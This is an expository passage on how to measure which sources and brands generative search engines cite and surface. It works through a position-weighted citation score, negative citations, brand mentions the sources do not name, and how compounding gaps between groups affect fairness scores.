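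Position-adjusted word count, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024, resembles a measure of the share of a reader's attention that each source cited in an answer receives. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026) describes it as the number of words in the sentences that cite a source, with earlier sentences given more weight, divided by the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words, and each counts half as much as the one before. The first cites source A, the second cites nothing, and the last two cite source B. A scores 20 / 80, or 0.25, and B scores (5 + 2.5) / 80, or 0.09, although B supports twice as many words. Dividing by the weighted length of 37.5 words instead would give attention shares of 53% for A and 20% for B, with the rest going to the uncited sentence.

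Like any other set of weights, the decay in this formula is a guess about readers. A citation also may not benefit the source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, warns that an answer may cite a source negatively, or for a claim the source doesn't support. A high score could then harm the source, as a high place in a search for "bad dentist" could harm a dentist.

People and organisations named in the sources may not appear in the answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that only 8.3% of the brands in the cited sources appeared in the answers. Answers can also include brands that the sources don't name. Chen and Koudas found that this was true of 46% of the mentions in which ChatGPT brought up a brand that wasn't in the question. The model had presumably learned about these brands in training. Counting a group's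 documents would miss both effects.

Names can change the outcome even when the facts and the exposure are the same. Chen and Koudas gave OpenAI's model product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names and told it that the names meant nothing. The same description reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. This resembles what happened to recent migrants in the shortlisting experiment, but the evidence concerns companies, and neither Chen and Koudas nor Jiang and colleagues measured demographic groups.

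*Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recommends separate measures of exposure to the model, citation, use in the answer, prominence and what the user does. Small gaps between groups multiply across these steps. If two groups' documents reach the model equally often, but one group's are 80% as likely to be cited and then 80% as likely to have their author named, that group's authors are named in answers 64% as often. A fairness score for the retrieved list would show no gap.
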